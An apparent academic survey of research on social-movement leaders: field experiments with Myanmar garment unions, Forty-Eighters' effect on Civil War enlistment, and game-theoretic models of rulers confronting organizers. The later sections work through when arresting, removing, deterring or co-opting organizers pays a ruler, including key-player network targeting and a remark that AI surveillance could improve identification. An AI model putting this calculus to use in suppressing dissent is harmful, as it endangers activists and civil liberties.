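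A modest core of committed activists can bring out a much larger crowd. Suppose the leader has called for action, and a supporter's expected gain from joining is 80 times the share of the audience that joins. Committed activists join regardless of what others do, and the rest of the audience have costs of joining spread evenly between 0 and 100. If nobody is committed, nobody joins. If 10 percent are committed, their participation alone raises the expected gain to 8, so everyone with a cost below 8 joins too. These people raise the expected gain further and bring in others, until about 36 percent of the audience has joined. If 20 percent are committed, about 56 percent join.

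The leader and the committed followers also encourage each other. In the model, the leader has to work to discover when the ruler is vulnerable, and this work is more worthwhile if followers are ready to spread the call. People are in turn more willing to prepare themselves for a leader who is likely to find such a moment. As a result, a small difference in the leader's ability can decide whether a movement is possible. Nobody prepares, and no movement starts, unless that ability is above a certain level. Even then, everyone may stay home if they expect others to.

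How able a leader needs to be depends on whether people think change is likely. When they do, a mediocre leader can attract committed followers, but when they don't, even a very able one may fail. Majumdar and Mukand use this to reconcile historians who emphasize great leaders with those who emphasize social conditions. They also find that a selfish leader can sometimes be more effective than a benevolent one. People have more reason to doubt a selfish leader's call to action, but they may become followers early to protect themselves from what that leader would do in power.

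These models describe how leaders could matter but give no evidence of how much they do. That is hard to measure by observing movements, because leaders tend to appear where people are already willing to act. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random which groups have a leader.

### Union leaders in Myanmar

*Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments with garment workers in Myanmar, run between December 2019 and March 2020. Unions had been legal there since 2011. The country's largest union confederation was preparing for negotiations over the national minimum wage and invited workers to Sunday sessions to discuss their views and living costs. The researchers helped organize the sessions and ran their experiments during them. They had planned to include 28 factory unions, but the pandemic stopped the work after 17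 had finished and two more had taken part in some of the sessions.

The study covered 18 union presidents, a secretary standing in for a president, 170 "line leaders" and 916 workers. Line leaders recruit members and pass messages between the workers and the elected leadership. Most get the role because union members recommend them. Neither line leaders nor presidents are paid for union work, and 41 percent of line leaders and 71 percent of presidents said that this work had put them at a disadvantage at the factory.

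According to the article's abstract, leaders earn less than other workers, but the evidence for this is weak. Line leaders earned about 1 percent less a month than workers in the same factory, and presidents about 10 percent less. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. Still, leaders had no clear pay advantage even though line leaders had worked in the garment industry about two years longer than ordinary workers, and presidents slightly longer than that.

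Leaders differed more clearly in personality. They were more outgoing, conscientious and persistent than other workers, and less anxious. When the researchers gave people 1,500 kyat (about a dollar) to keep or donate to an orphanage, workers gave 1,269 on average and line leaders gave 142 more. Presidents also did better than workers on a reasoning test. These results fit better with organizers who care about the cause than with organizers who want a salary. Ambition may play some part, since 21 percent of line leaders hoped to win elected union office, compared with 13 percent of workers.

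#### Do leaders change workers' views?

In the first experiment, 202 groups of five or six people discussed the minimum wage for 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned some groups a line leader from the workers' own factory, others a line leader from a different factory, and others no leader. Nobody announced the leaders or told them what to do. 914 workers gave their views before and after the discussion.

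Leaders moved workers toward the union's position. In groups without a leader, the minimum wage workers preferred after the discussion differed from the union leaders' typical preference by an average of 1,194 kyat a day. Having a leader in the group reduced this gap by 266 kyat, or 22 percent. If leaders had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Workers did not move detectably closer to the middle view in their own group, so the leaders seem to have promoted the union's position more than they helped the group compromise.

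The leaders rarely relied on their titles. Of the 105 groups with a leader and an available transcript, only five had someone who identified themselves as a leader. The people whom transcribers judged to be leading the discussion were often the first to mention the wage that the group wrote down. Other members spoke about a third fewer words when a leader was present, but they reported feeling more engaged and were more likely to think the group had reached a consensus.

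Leaders from other factories reduced the gap by 211 kyat, compared with 302 for leaders from the workers' own factory. The estimate for outsiders is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the estimate for insiders. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that friendships and formal authority cannot explain the whole effect. They think leaders' personal traits and the information leaders introduce matter more. Line leaders who resembled union presidents moved workers somewhat further than other line leaders did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

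Union leaders did not change what workers expected the minimum wage to be. The average gap between workers' and leaders' expectations shrank by only 12 kyat, from a base of 654. The experiment is therefore good evidence that organizers can unite people around a demand, but not that they can make people more confident of winning it.

#### Do leaders get people to act?

The second experiment matched the models of coordination more closely. After lunch, the researchers invited workers to give up the rest of their only day off to answer a survey on living costs, which the confederation would use in the wage negotiations. For each discussion group whose members all stayed, they promised to donate 8,000 kyat (about $5.60) to a training center for garment workers. This made each person's attendance more valuable if the others attended too.

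The researchers varied what a leader did in a sample of 790 workers. Some workers received their invitation from a leader and others from research staff. Some also learned either that a leader was inviting only one member of their group, or that a leader was inviting all but one. Others learned that a leader would see whether they stayed.

About a third of workers attended when told that a leader was inviting only one person. Attendance was 12 percentage points higher among workers told that the leader was inviting nearly everyone, as we would expect if workers cared how many others would come. But a difference this large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time even if the message had no effect, and Boudreau and colleagues call the result suggestive. The apparent effect was larger, at 22 points, among workers whose own invitation also came from a leader, though this estimate is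 uncertain too.

An invitation from a leader did not raise attendance by itself. This may be weak evidence about inspiration, because leaders and staff had to read the same script. Attendance was 4 points higher among workers who were told that a leader would see their choice, but this difference was also within the range of chance. Further analysis suggested that any such effect came more from workers wanting to make a good impression than from fear of punishment. Overall, the data weakly favor coordination over the other explanations.

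The researchers chose a survey because sending workers to a street protest would have put them in danger. Giving up a Sunday afternoon is a real sacrifice for someone who works six days a week, but it is much less serious than going to prison. The bonus for full attendance also gave workers a reason to coordinate that protesters may not have. Boudreau and colleagues mention an experiment by Davide Cantoni and colleagues with Hong Kong's democracy movement, in which people treated others' participation as a substitute for their own. If an organizer convinced such people that a huge crowd was coming, some of them might stay home.

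### German revolutionaries in the American Civil War

The Forty-Eighters provide evidence about people who risked their lives. They were Germans who took part in the revolutions of 1848–49 and left after these failed, many because the authorities forced them into exile. In the United States they campaigned against slavery, and later urged men to join the Union Army in the Civil War. In *Leadership and Social Movements*, Dippel and Heblich (2018) collected biographies of almost 500 Forty-Eighters and compared enlistment in the towns where they settled with enlistment elsewhere.

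The Civil War killed about 620,000 men across both sides, and a Union private earned around $13 a month, less than a farmhand. Yet almost 95 percent of Northern soldiers were volunteers, so the study can examine whether local leaders helped persuade them to enlist.

The Forty-Eighters might have chosen towns where people already opposed slavery, so Dippel and Heblich matched 54 towns with at least one Forty-Eighter to 207 towns in the same states that were similar in population, German-born residents, German newspapers and distance to rivers, among other things. Chicago, St. Louis and several other large cities dropped out because no other town in their states was similar enough. The enlistments could not have influenced whom Dippel and Heblich labeled as leaders, since the Forty-Eighters had become leaders in Germany more than a decade earlier.

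They report that enlistment was two-thirds higher in the Forty-Eighters' towns, or about eight more volunteers per 100 adult men than the typical 12. Their own figures seem to imply a larger increase, of about 80 percent, when the logarithmic estimates in their table are converted with the formula they give.

Similar towns can still differ in ways that researchers fail to measure, so Dippel and Heblich also used the chance involved in which ship each Forty-Eighter took. Many Forty-Eighters left in a hurry, without family in America or a planned destination. The voyage took up to ten weeks, long enough for them to make friends and hear about places to live. The researchers found 152 Forty-Eighters on 136 ships and used their fellow passengers' destinations to predict where they settled. About 46 percent ended up in a town that a fellow passenger had named. When the researchers randomly reassigned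 the Forty-Eighters to ships, the destinations of the passengers on those ships no longer predicted where the Forty-Eighters settled.

This method gave roughly the same effect on enlistment, but it would mislead us if the other passengers had also raised enlistment in the towns they named. Dippel and Heblich reduced this risk by allowing for how popular each town was among German immigrants in general. After accounting for the Forty-Eighters, they also found that other Germans who arrived in the same years had no separate effect on enlistment. The study therefore gives much better evidence that leaders caused people to act than a simple comparison of towns would.

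#### How the Forty-Eighters influenced people

Many Forty-Eighters had been journalists in Germany, and they founded or took over newspapers in America. They also helped found Turner societies, gymnastics clubs that became centers of antislavery politics, and some of these clubs enlisted as a group. In the matched sample, having a Forty-Eighter made a town 22 percentage points more likely to have a German newspaper and 13 points more likely to have a Turner society. These differences account for about a quarter of the effect on enlistment, although that calculation requires strong assumptions about what else the newspapers and clubs had in common.

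Public events seem to have raised enlistment quickly. Dippel and Heblich found 27 newspaper reports of Forty-Eighters giving speeches, organizing rallies or otherwise encouraging enlistment. Enlistment in the town was about 60 percent higher in the week of such an event and the week after, then returned to normal. When a Forty-Eighter enlisted, enlistment in the town rose by about 70 percent that week and 40 percent the next. The speakers may have chosen moments when people were already preparing to enlist, so we can't be sure that they caused these increases. But the pattern fits a coordination problem. Young men often enlisted together so that they could serve in the same unit, and they could use a speech or a well-known neighbor's decision as a signal to go.

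Enlisting was at least as dangerous as many kinds of protest, so the study shows that organizers can lead people to take serious risks, but not that they can do so against a ruler in control of the country. The volunteers were joining a government's army, which paid and armed them. The Forty-Eighters could also publish newspapers, run clubs and speak in public, all of which a ruler facing similar opposition might ban.

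The Forty-Eighters' influence seems to have continued after men enlisted. Using records of more than two million soldiers, Dippel and Heblich found that desertion was 23 to 31 percent lower in companies with a Forty-Eighter as captain, depending on which other factors they controlled for. This evidence is weaker than that on enlistment because there were only 22 such captains, and they were not assigned at random.

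It is hard to tell how much of this came from changing what people expected of their neighbors and how much from changing what they believed was right. Values do seem to have changed. Between 1909 and 1965, towns where Forty-Eighters had lived before the war were about 22 percentage points more likely than similar towns to have a chapter of the NAACP, the main national organization campaigning for Black Americans' rights. Expectations about who would enlist in 1861 could hardly explain that difference, although Forty-Eighters who moved or remained active after the war may have contributed to it.

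## How a ruler chooses whom to target

A ruler who faces a capable organizer has to weigh the benefit of leadership removal against its cost and the risks of backlash and succession. We can put these considerations into a rough rule, which is only a way of summarizing the problem and does not come from any of the models discussed below. Removing an organizer pays if:

(1 − chance of adequate replacement) × fall in the movement's chance of success × ruler's stake > cost of the act + expected cost of backlash

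The stake is what the ruler would lose if the movement won. We assume for simplicity that an adequate replacement fully restores the movement's chance of success, and that anyone less able doesn't restore it at all.

Suppose the tenants' reform would cost the ruler 100,000. The campaign has a 0.2 chance of winning with its organizer, and no chance if nobody pays the rewards. If there is a 0.4 chance that someone equally able steps in, removing the organizer is worth 0.6 × 0.2 × 100,000, or 12,000, to the ruler. Arresting and holding the organizer costs 3,000. The arrest also carries a 0.1 chance of a riot that would do 50,000 in damage, which adds an expected cost of 5,000. The ruler therefore gains an expected 4,000 from the arrest, but would lose money if the chance of replacement were above 0.6.

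Rulers can have very different amounts at stake. A mayor who gives in to the tenants loses some money, while a dictator who loses to a revolution may soon be killed. Removing an organizer can therefore make sense for the dictator even if it barely reduces the danger. The chance that someone will replace the organizer and the damage from a backlash are harder to estimate than the stakes, because the ruler has to guess how people will react to the removal.

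The rule also treats everyone else's plans as fixed, but organizers and their followers act on what they expect the ruler to do. Several game theorists have studied what happens when each side anticipates the other's actions.

### Lenin and the tsar

John Roemer's 1985 game between Lenin and the tsar treats a revolution as a contest for supporters. Yildirim (2012), in *Game Theoretical Models of Revolution and Democratization*, sets out the moves. The tsar goes first and announces a penalty for each citizen, anywhere from nothing to the person's whole income, which they will pay if they join a revolt that fails. Lenin then announces how he would divide the country's income after a victory. The tsar wants to make the chance of a successful revolution as small as possible, and Lenin wants to make it as large as possible. A citizen joins if:

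(chance of winning × income Lenin promises) + (chance of losing × (current income − penalty)) > current income

This condition ignores free riding. Roemer assumes that Lenin has enough charisma to overcome that problem, but not enough to make people join a revolt that would leave them worse off on average.

Lenin pays his recruits by taking income from everyone else. He can therefore assemble a group only if:

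chance of winning × income of everyone outside the group > chance of losing × the group's total penalties

Suppose the country's total income is 100 and the potential rebels earn 40 of it, leaving 60 to take. If their penalties add up to 15, they will rebel if their chance of winning is above 0.2. If the tsar threatens them with the loss of all 40, they need a chance above 0.4. When their actual chance is 0.25, the heavier penalties stop the revolt. But if those penalties make the rebels angry enough to raise their chance to 0.45, the revolt goes ahead and is nearly twice as likely to succeed.

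The tsar's choice depends on whether penalties improve the rebels' chance of winning. If they never do, he can threaten everyone with total ruin without harming himself. If they do even slightly, he will not go that far. He keeps a penalty high only if lowering it would allow some more dangerous group to form. When everyone faces the maximum, any such group that included the richest citizen would also have to include everyone poorer, because poorer people are cheaper to recruit and, by assumption, fight at least as hard. But a group that includes everyone has nobody left to take income from, so it cannot form. The tsar can therefore safely reduce the richest citizen's penalty. This argument supports leniency only for the richest citizen, but Roemer argues that treating the poor harshly and the rich lightly can be the tsar's best strategy.

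Lenin's promises to the poor can be strategic too. At an even chance of victory, someone who earns 2 and stands to lose all of it will join only if promised more than 4, while someone who earns 10 must be promised more than 20. When penalties rise with income like this, Lenin does best to recruit everyone below some level of income and pay them at the expense of the rich. Roemer argued that a Lenin who refused on principle to redistribute to the poor would have had only strategies that were unlikely to succeed, but he did not conclude that Lenin favored redistribution only because it worked.

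The tsar in this game can punish only Lenin's followers. He cannot arrest Lenin or offer concessions, although Yildirim points out that many European governments made concessions in the nineteenth century. The game is most useful for showing that how much backlash hurts the ruler depends on how severe he chooses to be.

### How penalties on followers produce a vanguard

Punishing followers also changes how an opponent spends money. *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* (Persico, 2023) models a ruler and a challenger who each promise benefits to citizens. Every citizen must openly support one side, and the winner later withholds benefits from those who backed the loser. The ruler can also punish the challenger's supporters during the contest, a penalty they suffer even if the challenger wins.

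In the simplest version, people who backed the loser get nothing from the winner, and a promise smaller than the penalty attracts nobody. Small promises are therefore a waste of the challenger's money. If the challenger cannot afford to promise everyone at least a certain amount, it is better to promise that amount to some people and nothing to the rest:

amount = penalty + √(penalty × ruler's promise + penalty²)

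Suppose each side can promise an average of 24 per tenant, and the ruler promises everyone 24. With a penalty of 3, the amount is 12, which the challenger can afford, so the challenger promises every tenant the same. With a penalty of 25, the amount rises to 60. The challenger would win no support by promising everyone 24, so it promises 60 each to 40 percent of the tenants. The heavier penalty still helps the ruler, whose vulnerability on Persico's index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls from about 0.44 to 0.17.

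Persico calls the favored citizens a revolutionary vanguard, although in the model they do not act before anyone else. The challenger has to choose them at random, because otherwise the ruler could identify them and outbid the challenger for their support. Random choice would presumably also make them harder to arrest. A ruler who punishes ordinary supporters heavily is therefore likely to face an opposition that depends on fewer people. The ruler would gain more from removing each of them, but they may be hard to find.

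The ruler's own favors follow a different pattern. A challenger must offer more to win over people who cannot tell when a revolt is likely to succeed, and if successful revolts are rare enough, neither the challenger nor the ruler offers them anything. Persico illustrates this with tsarist Russia, where the state neglected scattered peasants but gave some protection to factory workers, who could organize more easily. An employer who illegally cut wages risked a fine of 100 rubles, or up to three months in prison if the cut had led to unrest. Persico acknowledges that the example is only a sketch, but the law suggests that officials cared more about the unrest than about the wages.

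### Announcing an order of arrest

A ruler may not need to find the organizers at all if a threat can keep everyone at home. Basu, in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, imagines a tyrant with ten places in jail and 10 million citizens who all want him gone. He will fall if a million of them protest, and they have already agreed on a date. Protesting is worth 100 to each citizen, staying home is worth nothing, and going to jail for life costs 200. Someone whose chance of going to jail is p will protest if:

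100 − 200p > 0

A person therefore stays home if the chance is one-half or more. The table shows what happens under different announcements if people otherwise expect a mass turnout.

| Whom the tyrant says he will jail | Who stays home | Does he fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten protesters at random | Nobody, since each person's chance of jail is one in a million | Yes |
| Ten named people, if they protest | Those ten | Yes |
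| Ten out of twenty named people, if they protest | Those twenty | Yes |
| The ten oldest protesters | Everyone | No |

In Basu's story, the tyrant has given up hope and picks the oldest protesters as an act of kindness, because they will spend the fewest years in jail. He is astonished when nobody comes. The citizens, who all have different ages, have reasoned as follows:

1. The ten oldest people know that they will go to jail if they protest, whoever else turns out, so they stay home.
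2. The next ten work this out. With the ten oldest at home, they would themselves be the oldest protesters, so they stay home too.
3. The ten after them can follow both of these steps and reach the same conclusion, and so on down to the youngest person in the country.

Even without the announcement, everyone might have stayed home, because nobody wants to be one of a handful of protesters. But a mass protest was also an equilibrium, and the announced order eliminates it. In principle, the tyrant could rule out a mass protest with a single place in jail by promising to arrest only the oldest protester.

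#### What the threat depends on

Basu's argument assumes that the rule and everyone's age are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. It also assumes that people trust one another to reason correctly. The tyrant only has to keep turnout below a million, so the reasoning can fail among the youngest, but it still has to work for about 900,000 groups of ten. It is hard to believe that anyone would rely on so many inferences about strangers.

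Basu emphasizes that common knowledge is sufficient but not necessary, since cautious people may stay home even if they are unsure of the order. A ruler can also simplify the announcement. Dividing the population into 500,000 groups of 20 would halve the number of steps, and each member of the group in danger would still face a one-half chance of jail. More realistically, a ruler might promise to arrest opposition leaders first, then critical journalists if no leaders protest, and then some other category. The categories have to be small, because if 1,000 journalists all protested and the jail had ten places, each would face only a 1 percent chance of jail.

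People whom threats cannot deter are a more serious problem for the ruler. Basu's examples are Mahatma Gandhi, Václav Havel, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King. In the game, ten such people could be enough to defeat the tyrant. If everyone knows that the ten will protest regardless, everyone younger than all of them can protest safely, because the ten will fill the jail. The tyrant then falls if this safe group is large enough. Arresting the ten in advance would also fill the jail, so the tyrant would have to exile them, kill them or build a bigger jail.

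Basu also treats jail as equally bad for a protester whether or not the tyrant falls, although a successful revolution would probably free the prisoners. If people expected to go free after a victory, the oldest citizens would have much less reason to avoid a protest they were sure would succeed. Basu argues that rulers have used similar methods, sometimes without understanding why they worked, and mentions Belarus, where protesters deserted the streets after large demonstrations against Alexander Lukashenko. But he does not show that people there stayed home because of the order in which protesters would be arrested.

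### When a ruler prefers a radical opponent

Punishing organizers can backfire even if it makes nobody angry. Shadmehr and Bernhardt, in *Vanguards in Revolution*, model a vanguard that decides whether to revolt and a citizen who then decides whether to follow. The revolution succeeds only if both take part, and a vanguard that revolts alone faces punishment. Each has some private information about how good life would be after the revolution, so the citizen treats the vanguard's decision as evidence. A cautious vanguard that revolts probably has good reason to, but the citizen learns little when a very radical one revolts, because it would have done so on almost any information.

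The chance of a successful revolution is the chance that the vanguard acts multiplied by the chance that the citizen then follows. Suppose a cautious vanguard would act 20 percent of the time and the citizen would follow in 60 percent of those cases, so the chance of success would be 12 percent. If a moderate vanguard acted 50 percent of the time and the citizen followed in 40 percent of those cases, the chance would be 20 percent. If an extreme vanguard acted 90 percent of the time but the citizen followed in only 10 percent of those cases, it would be 9 percent. Shadmehr and Bernhardt find a similar pattern in their numerical example, where the danger to the ruler rises and then falls as the vanguard becomes more radical.

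A ruler would most like to face a vanguard too timid to act, but may prefer an extreme vanguard to a moderate one. Similarly, a ruler can be better off with no penalty for leading a failed revolt than with a moderate one. A very harsh penalty stops the vanguard from trying, but a moderate one may only make it more selective, and people are then readier to follow when it does act. For the same reason, a ruler who already rewards citizens well for loyalty may increase the danger by also punishing the vanguard somewhat more harshly.

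Shadmehr and Bernhardt think this could explain why, according to a 2014 newspaper report, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, funded and cooperated with al-Qaeda while it was fighting him. They also mention Iran, where the Shah's government dealt harshly with street protesters in the early 1960s but detained the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini only briefly and later exiled him. Neither example shows that the ruler was trying to discredit the opposition by sparing its radicals.

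A ruler who has spared the radicals and suppressed the moderates would be in a very poor position if support suddenly shifted to the radicals, as it did in Iran. In the model, people whose lives become bad enough suddenly prefer a vanguard that will revolt regardless of its information. Shadmehr and Bernhardt use this to explain why support moved so quickly from moderate opponents of the Shah to Khomeini in the years before the 1979 revolution.

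#### Leaders who emerge from the crowd

Removing an established vanguard may let other people take the lead. Shadmehr and Bernhardt also study what happens when any citizen can act first. People are then more reluctant to begin, because each can wait for somebody else to take the risk. But when someone does begin, the others see this as stronger evidence that the revolution is worthwhile and are more likely to join. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's numerical examples, a successful revolution is more likely with such leaders than with an established vanguard, unless the punishment for leading a failed revolt is small.

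This comparison assumes that amateurs can lead a revolution as well as professionals. Lenin argued that they could not, because the police would catch them before their protests spread. In countries where he was right, a ruler would gain far more by removing the professionals than the comparison suggests.

### The most visible person may not matter most

The person who does the most for a movement is not always the one whose loss would hurt it most. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, showed this in a model where people work harder when their contacts work harder. Each person's effort depends on their centrality, a measure that counts every route through the network starting from that person and gives less weight to longer routes. Removing someone eliminates their own effort and also reduces everyone else's. The key player is the person whose removal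 reduces total effort the most, and the reduction is:

centrality² / weight of the routes that start and end with that person

The example has 11 people. Ten of them are split into two groups of five, and everyone within a group knows everyone else. The last person is a bridge who knows two members of each group. The four members who know the bridge have five contacts each, while the bridge and the other six members have four each. The table measures effort as a multiple of what a person with no contacts would do.

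| Person | Effort when influence is weak | Loss if removed | Effort when influence is strong | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| A member who knows the bridge | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Any other member | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The members who know the bridge, the person who links the two groups, always work hardest. When people influence one another only weakly, removing one of these members also does the most damage. When influence is strong, removing the bridge does the most damage, because the two groups can no longer encourage each other without that person. A ruler who looked only for the busiest members would miss this, although in this example removing one of them does almost as much damage.

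Choosing two targets can be harder than choosing one. When influence is strong, a ruler who removed the bridge and then the best remaining target would cut total effort from about 92 to 35. Removing the best pair, one of the bridge's contacts in each group, would cut it to about 24. A ruler who plans several arrests should therefore choose the targets together.

*Who is the Key Player?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to delinquency among American teenagers, using data on their friendships. The key player was not necessarily the most active delinquent, and the paper estimates that removing the key player would reduce delinquency much more than removing the most active one. Groups of teenage friends are very different from political movements, but the result suggests that the distinction can matter in real networks.

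Ballester and colleagues assume that the remaining people keep their contacts and make no new ones. If someone else quickly connected the two groups, removing the first bridge would achieve much less. The ruler also has to know who is in contact with whom and how strongly they influence one another, which a secret movement tries to hide.

### Targeting the wrong person

The rule at the start applies only if the ruler has identified the organizer correctly. If the ruler is unsure, we have to multiply the benefit of removal by the chance that the suspect is the organizer. In the tenants' example, the benefit was 12,000 and the costs were 8,000, so removal is worthwhile only if the ruler is more than two-thirds sure. The threshold is probably higher, since arresting an innocent person may well cause more backlash than arresting the organizer.

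Informants may leave the ruler far less sure than that. Suppose they have an 80 percent chance of naming the organizer but wrongly accuse 1 percent of the other tenants. Among 10,000 tenants, they will accuse about 101 people, of whom at most one is the organizer. Nearly every accusation is false because there are so many innocent tenants. Arresting all the accused at 3,000 each would cost about 303,000, for an expected benefit of 9,600. Better surveillance, including by AI systems, could reduce these errors.

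Movements can deliberately make their organizers harder to identify. Lenin argued that the police could easily penetrate a broad workers' organization with elections and reports. He wanted a small, secret organization of trained revolutionaries, and thought that the more strictly it limited its membership, the harder it would be to uncover. But a ruler who finds a few members of such an organization may have found most of the people the movement depends on.

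Frequent mistaken arrests also weaken the deterrent against real organizers by reducing the extra risk that comes from organizing. In the organizer's accounts, the risk of prison had an expected cost of 3,000, enough to wipe out the campaign's surplus of 2,000. If the police are so careless that someone who stays out of politics runs half that risk, organizing adds an expected cost of only 1,500. That is less than the surplus, so the campaign is worthwhile again.

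A ruler who is unsure about a suspect has good reason to avoid killing them, because killing is the one measure the ruler cannot reverse. Paying the wrong person wastes money, but is much less likely than killing them to bring a crowd into the street.

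## Buying organizers off

Co-optation can stop a campaign cheaply, because the ruler only has to offer more than the organizer expects to gain by carrying on. The tenants' organizer expects a surplus of 2,000, so any offer above that should be enough. The ruler faces a 0.2 chance of a reform that would cost 100,000, which is an expected loss of 20,000. If nobody would replace the organizer, any price between 2,000 and 20,000 leaves both sides better off. But arresting the organizer had a total expected cost of 8,000, so a ruler willing to make arrests has no reason to pay more than that.

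Paying the tenants to stay home would cost nearly 24 times as much as buying off the organizer. To keep turnout below 500, the ruler would have to pay 9,501 tenants at least the 5.01 that each gains by joining, or about 47,600 in all. A ruler who knew which 500 had signed up could pay only them, but the organizer could then sign up others.

Buying off an organizer costs more as the campaign goes on. Once the organizer has paid to collect dues, hand out rewards and print leaflets, quitting no longer saves that money. The ruler must then offer 12,000 to match a 0.2 chance of an office worth 60,000. An earlier offer can be smaller, but it is hard then to tell a capable organizer from someone who has merely announced a campaign.

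### When more organizers come forward

Buying off organizers saves the ruler money only while few people can do the job. Suppose that a new organizer appears each time the ruler pays one off, and that each wants 2,000. The 24th payment would raise the total from 46,000 to 48,000, at which point paying the tenants would have been cheaper. A sensible ruler would stop long before then, since ten payments equal the 20,000 that the campaign threatened to cost.

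If the chance of another organizer appearing is the same after every payment, a ruler who pays them all can expect to spend:

price of one organizer / (1 − chance that another appears)

This comes to about 3,300 with a 0.4 chance and 20,000 with a 0.9 chance, and in the second case the ruler might as well let the campaign go ahead.

Paying generously probably raises that chance, because people who would never have organized anything may start a campaign to be paid to stop. The ruler can discourage them by paying only organizers who have already brought people out. But those organizers have spent much of their money, so their price will be closer to 12,000 than to 2,000.

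### Why each side may doubt the other

Neither side can easily hold the other to the deal. The ruler wants the organizer to cooperate and send supporters home, but has less reason to keep paying once they have gone. An organizer who gets the money first can spend it on the next campaign. Kavasoglu (2022), in *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule*, notes that autocracies have no impartial authority to enforce such an agreement. Paying in installments protects the ruler, who can stop if the organizer returns to the streets, but it raises the organizer's risk of not being paid in full.

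A cabinet post can help a politician who joins the government keep a following, according to *Democratic Subversion* (Arriola, DeVaro and Meng, 2021). Ministers can profit from government contracts, give jobs to allies and direct public money to their supporters. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi brought the opposition leader Raila Odinga into the cabinet in 2001. Odinga's party had been donating a little over $3,000 a month at the fundraising rallies where Kenyan politicians courted voters. In the 15 months after the appointment, it donated more than $5,500 a month.

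Regular elections also give a president a reason to keep promises. If he cheats the politicians he has bought, they can unite against him at the next election, much as the captains in Myerson's model can abandon a leader together. The tenants' organizer has no such protection after a single campaign, so it is safer for him to be paid in advance.

The resources that make a post attractive can also make its holder more dangerous. In Senegal, President Abdou Diouf wanted to bring his rival Abdoulaye Wade into the cabinet, but members of the ruling party blocked the first post he offered because they thought it too powerful. Wade eventually became a minister and used the experience to help defeat Diouf in the 2000 presidential election. Arriola and colleagues suggest that incumbents may therefore prefer to buy off weaker opponents, who cost less and are less threatening.

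### Activists who desert a leader

Organizers also have to consider how their own supporters will react. In 2010, Togo's president, Faure Gnassingbé, whose family had ruled for nearly half a century, won an election that the opposition said was rigged. Gilchrist Olympio, leader of the main opposition party, the Union of Forces for Change, tacitly accepted the result in return for several cabinet posts for the party. Thousands of its members joined protests against him, some carrying signs that read "Down with the Traitors". Leaders of the other main opposition group publicly refused to make a deal.

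Grant Buckles begins the doctoral thesis *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (2017) with this episode. Buckles argues that activists give a ruler reason to buy off an opposition leader but also make the leader harder to buy off. They recruit members and bring people to protests, so a party without them poses no threat and will receive no offer. But activists dislike the regime and tend to desert a leader who cooperates with it, so a leader who depends on them heavily may lose more by accepting an offer than by refusing it.

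For example, suppose the tenants' organizer has a loyal group of activists who are worth 5,000 to the organizer in future campaigns and who will all leave if the organizer sells out. The organizer's price then rises from 2,000 to 7,000. With a 0.4 chance of an equally able replacement, removing the organizer is still worth 12,000 to the ruler, so the two can agree. But if the activists are worth 15,000, the price is 17,000 and there is no deal. The ruler and the organizer then fight, though both would have paid to avoid it. Buckles's article on the model, *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (2017), likewise concludes that activism can weaken a ruler's control but may encourage wasteful conflict.

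#### Parties with one leader and parties with several

In a party with unitary leadership, nobody else can take over, and the activists' main threat is to leave. A party with divided leadership has secondary leaders who might replace the leader. We might expect this to make a deal riskier, since an ambitious deputy could use the activists' anger to take control of the party.

Buckles found that strong activists can also have the opposite effect. Some deputies want to lead the party for the money and posts a leader can get from the regime. If the activists are strong, a new leader would have to confront the regime instead of bargaining with it, so these deputies find the position less attractive and are less likely to challenge the current leader. The current leader can then make a deal more safely. Buckles concludes that activists have less influence over negotiations when leadership is divided,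 which can make collusion with the regime more likely.

Buckles's data on opposition parties in 20 nondemocratic African countries from 1990 to 2014 do not fit this conclusion well. Parties with secondary leaders were more likely to resist co-optation, as were parties with strong organizations. Perhaps the fear of being replaced matters more in practice than the model's other effect.

Refusals are hard to study because outsiders usually see only the offers that leaders accept. A party outside the cabinet may have turned down a post or never been offered one. Buckles used a statistical method that jointly estimates the ruler's decision to make an offer and the leader's decision to accept it. The method requires factors that affect only one of the two decisions, and the reliability of its results depends on how well those factors are chosen.

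The thesis also reports that parties organized less anti-government activity when they held cabinet posts, as a ruler would hope. But leaders who accept posts may have been less inclined to protest in the first place.

Voters seem more forgiving than activists. *Why Vote for a Co-Opted Party?*, an article on elections in authoritarian regimes, notes evidence that people often keep voting for opposition parties that have failed to stop a government from gaining power. Some voters may benefit from the jobs and projects a minister can provide. A leader who depends on such voters can do without some activists, especially if the party no longer plans to protest.

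### Which parties make deals?

Kavasoglu tested similar ideas in more countries. The study covers 316 opposition parties in 63 electoral autocracies, undemocratic regimes that hold formally competitive elections. It follows parties that won more than 5 percent of the vote through 251 legislative elections between 1970 and 2019. This gives 586 observations, each of one party after one election.

A party counts as co-opted if it did at least one of four things during the following term:

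- It joined an electoral coalition led by the incumbent.
- One of its members took a cabinet post without resigning or being expelled.
- It informally supported the incumbent's election campaign.
- It supported most of the government's policy initiatives.

By this definition, parties were co-opted in 233 cases, or about 40 percent.

Kavasoglu expected parties with extensive organizations to resist being bought off. Local branches, many activists and ties to groups such as unions or churches help their leaders survive in opposition, so they can demand more in return for cooperating. In Tanzania, the opposition party Chadema built about 17,000 local branches. Kavasoglu also expected resistance from parties whose leaders share decisions with lower-ranking members, because those members can block a deal. Experts on each country rated the parties on these features. The statistical analysis accounted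 for differences between parties and countries, and for factors such as natural resources, the level of democracy and how often the regime had co-opted the party before.

The results supported both expectations. Parties with extensive organizations, and parties that spread authority more widely, were less likely to be co-opted, especially when they were ideologically distant from the ruling party. Kavasoglu measured this distance by comparing the parties' positions on the economy and their commitment to democratic principles.

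The definition of co-optation makes the finding about ideology harder to interpret. A party that votes for most government bills may agree with them, especially if its views are close to the government's. The study also does not distinguish parties that refused an offer from those that never received one.

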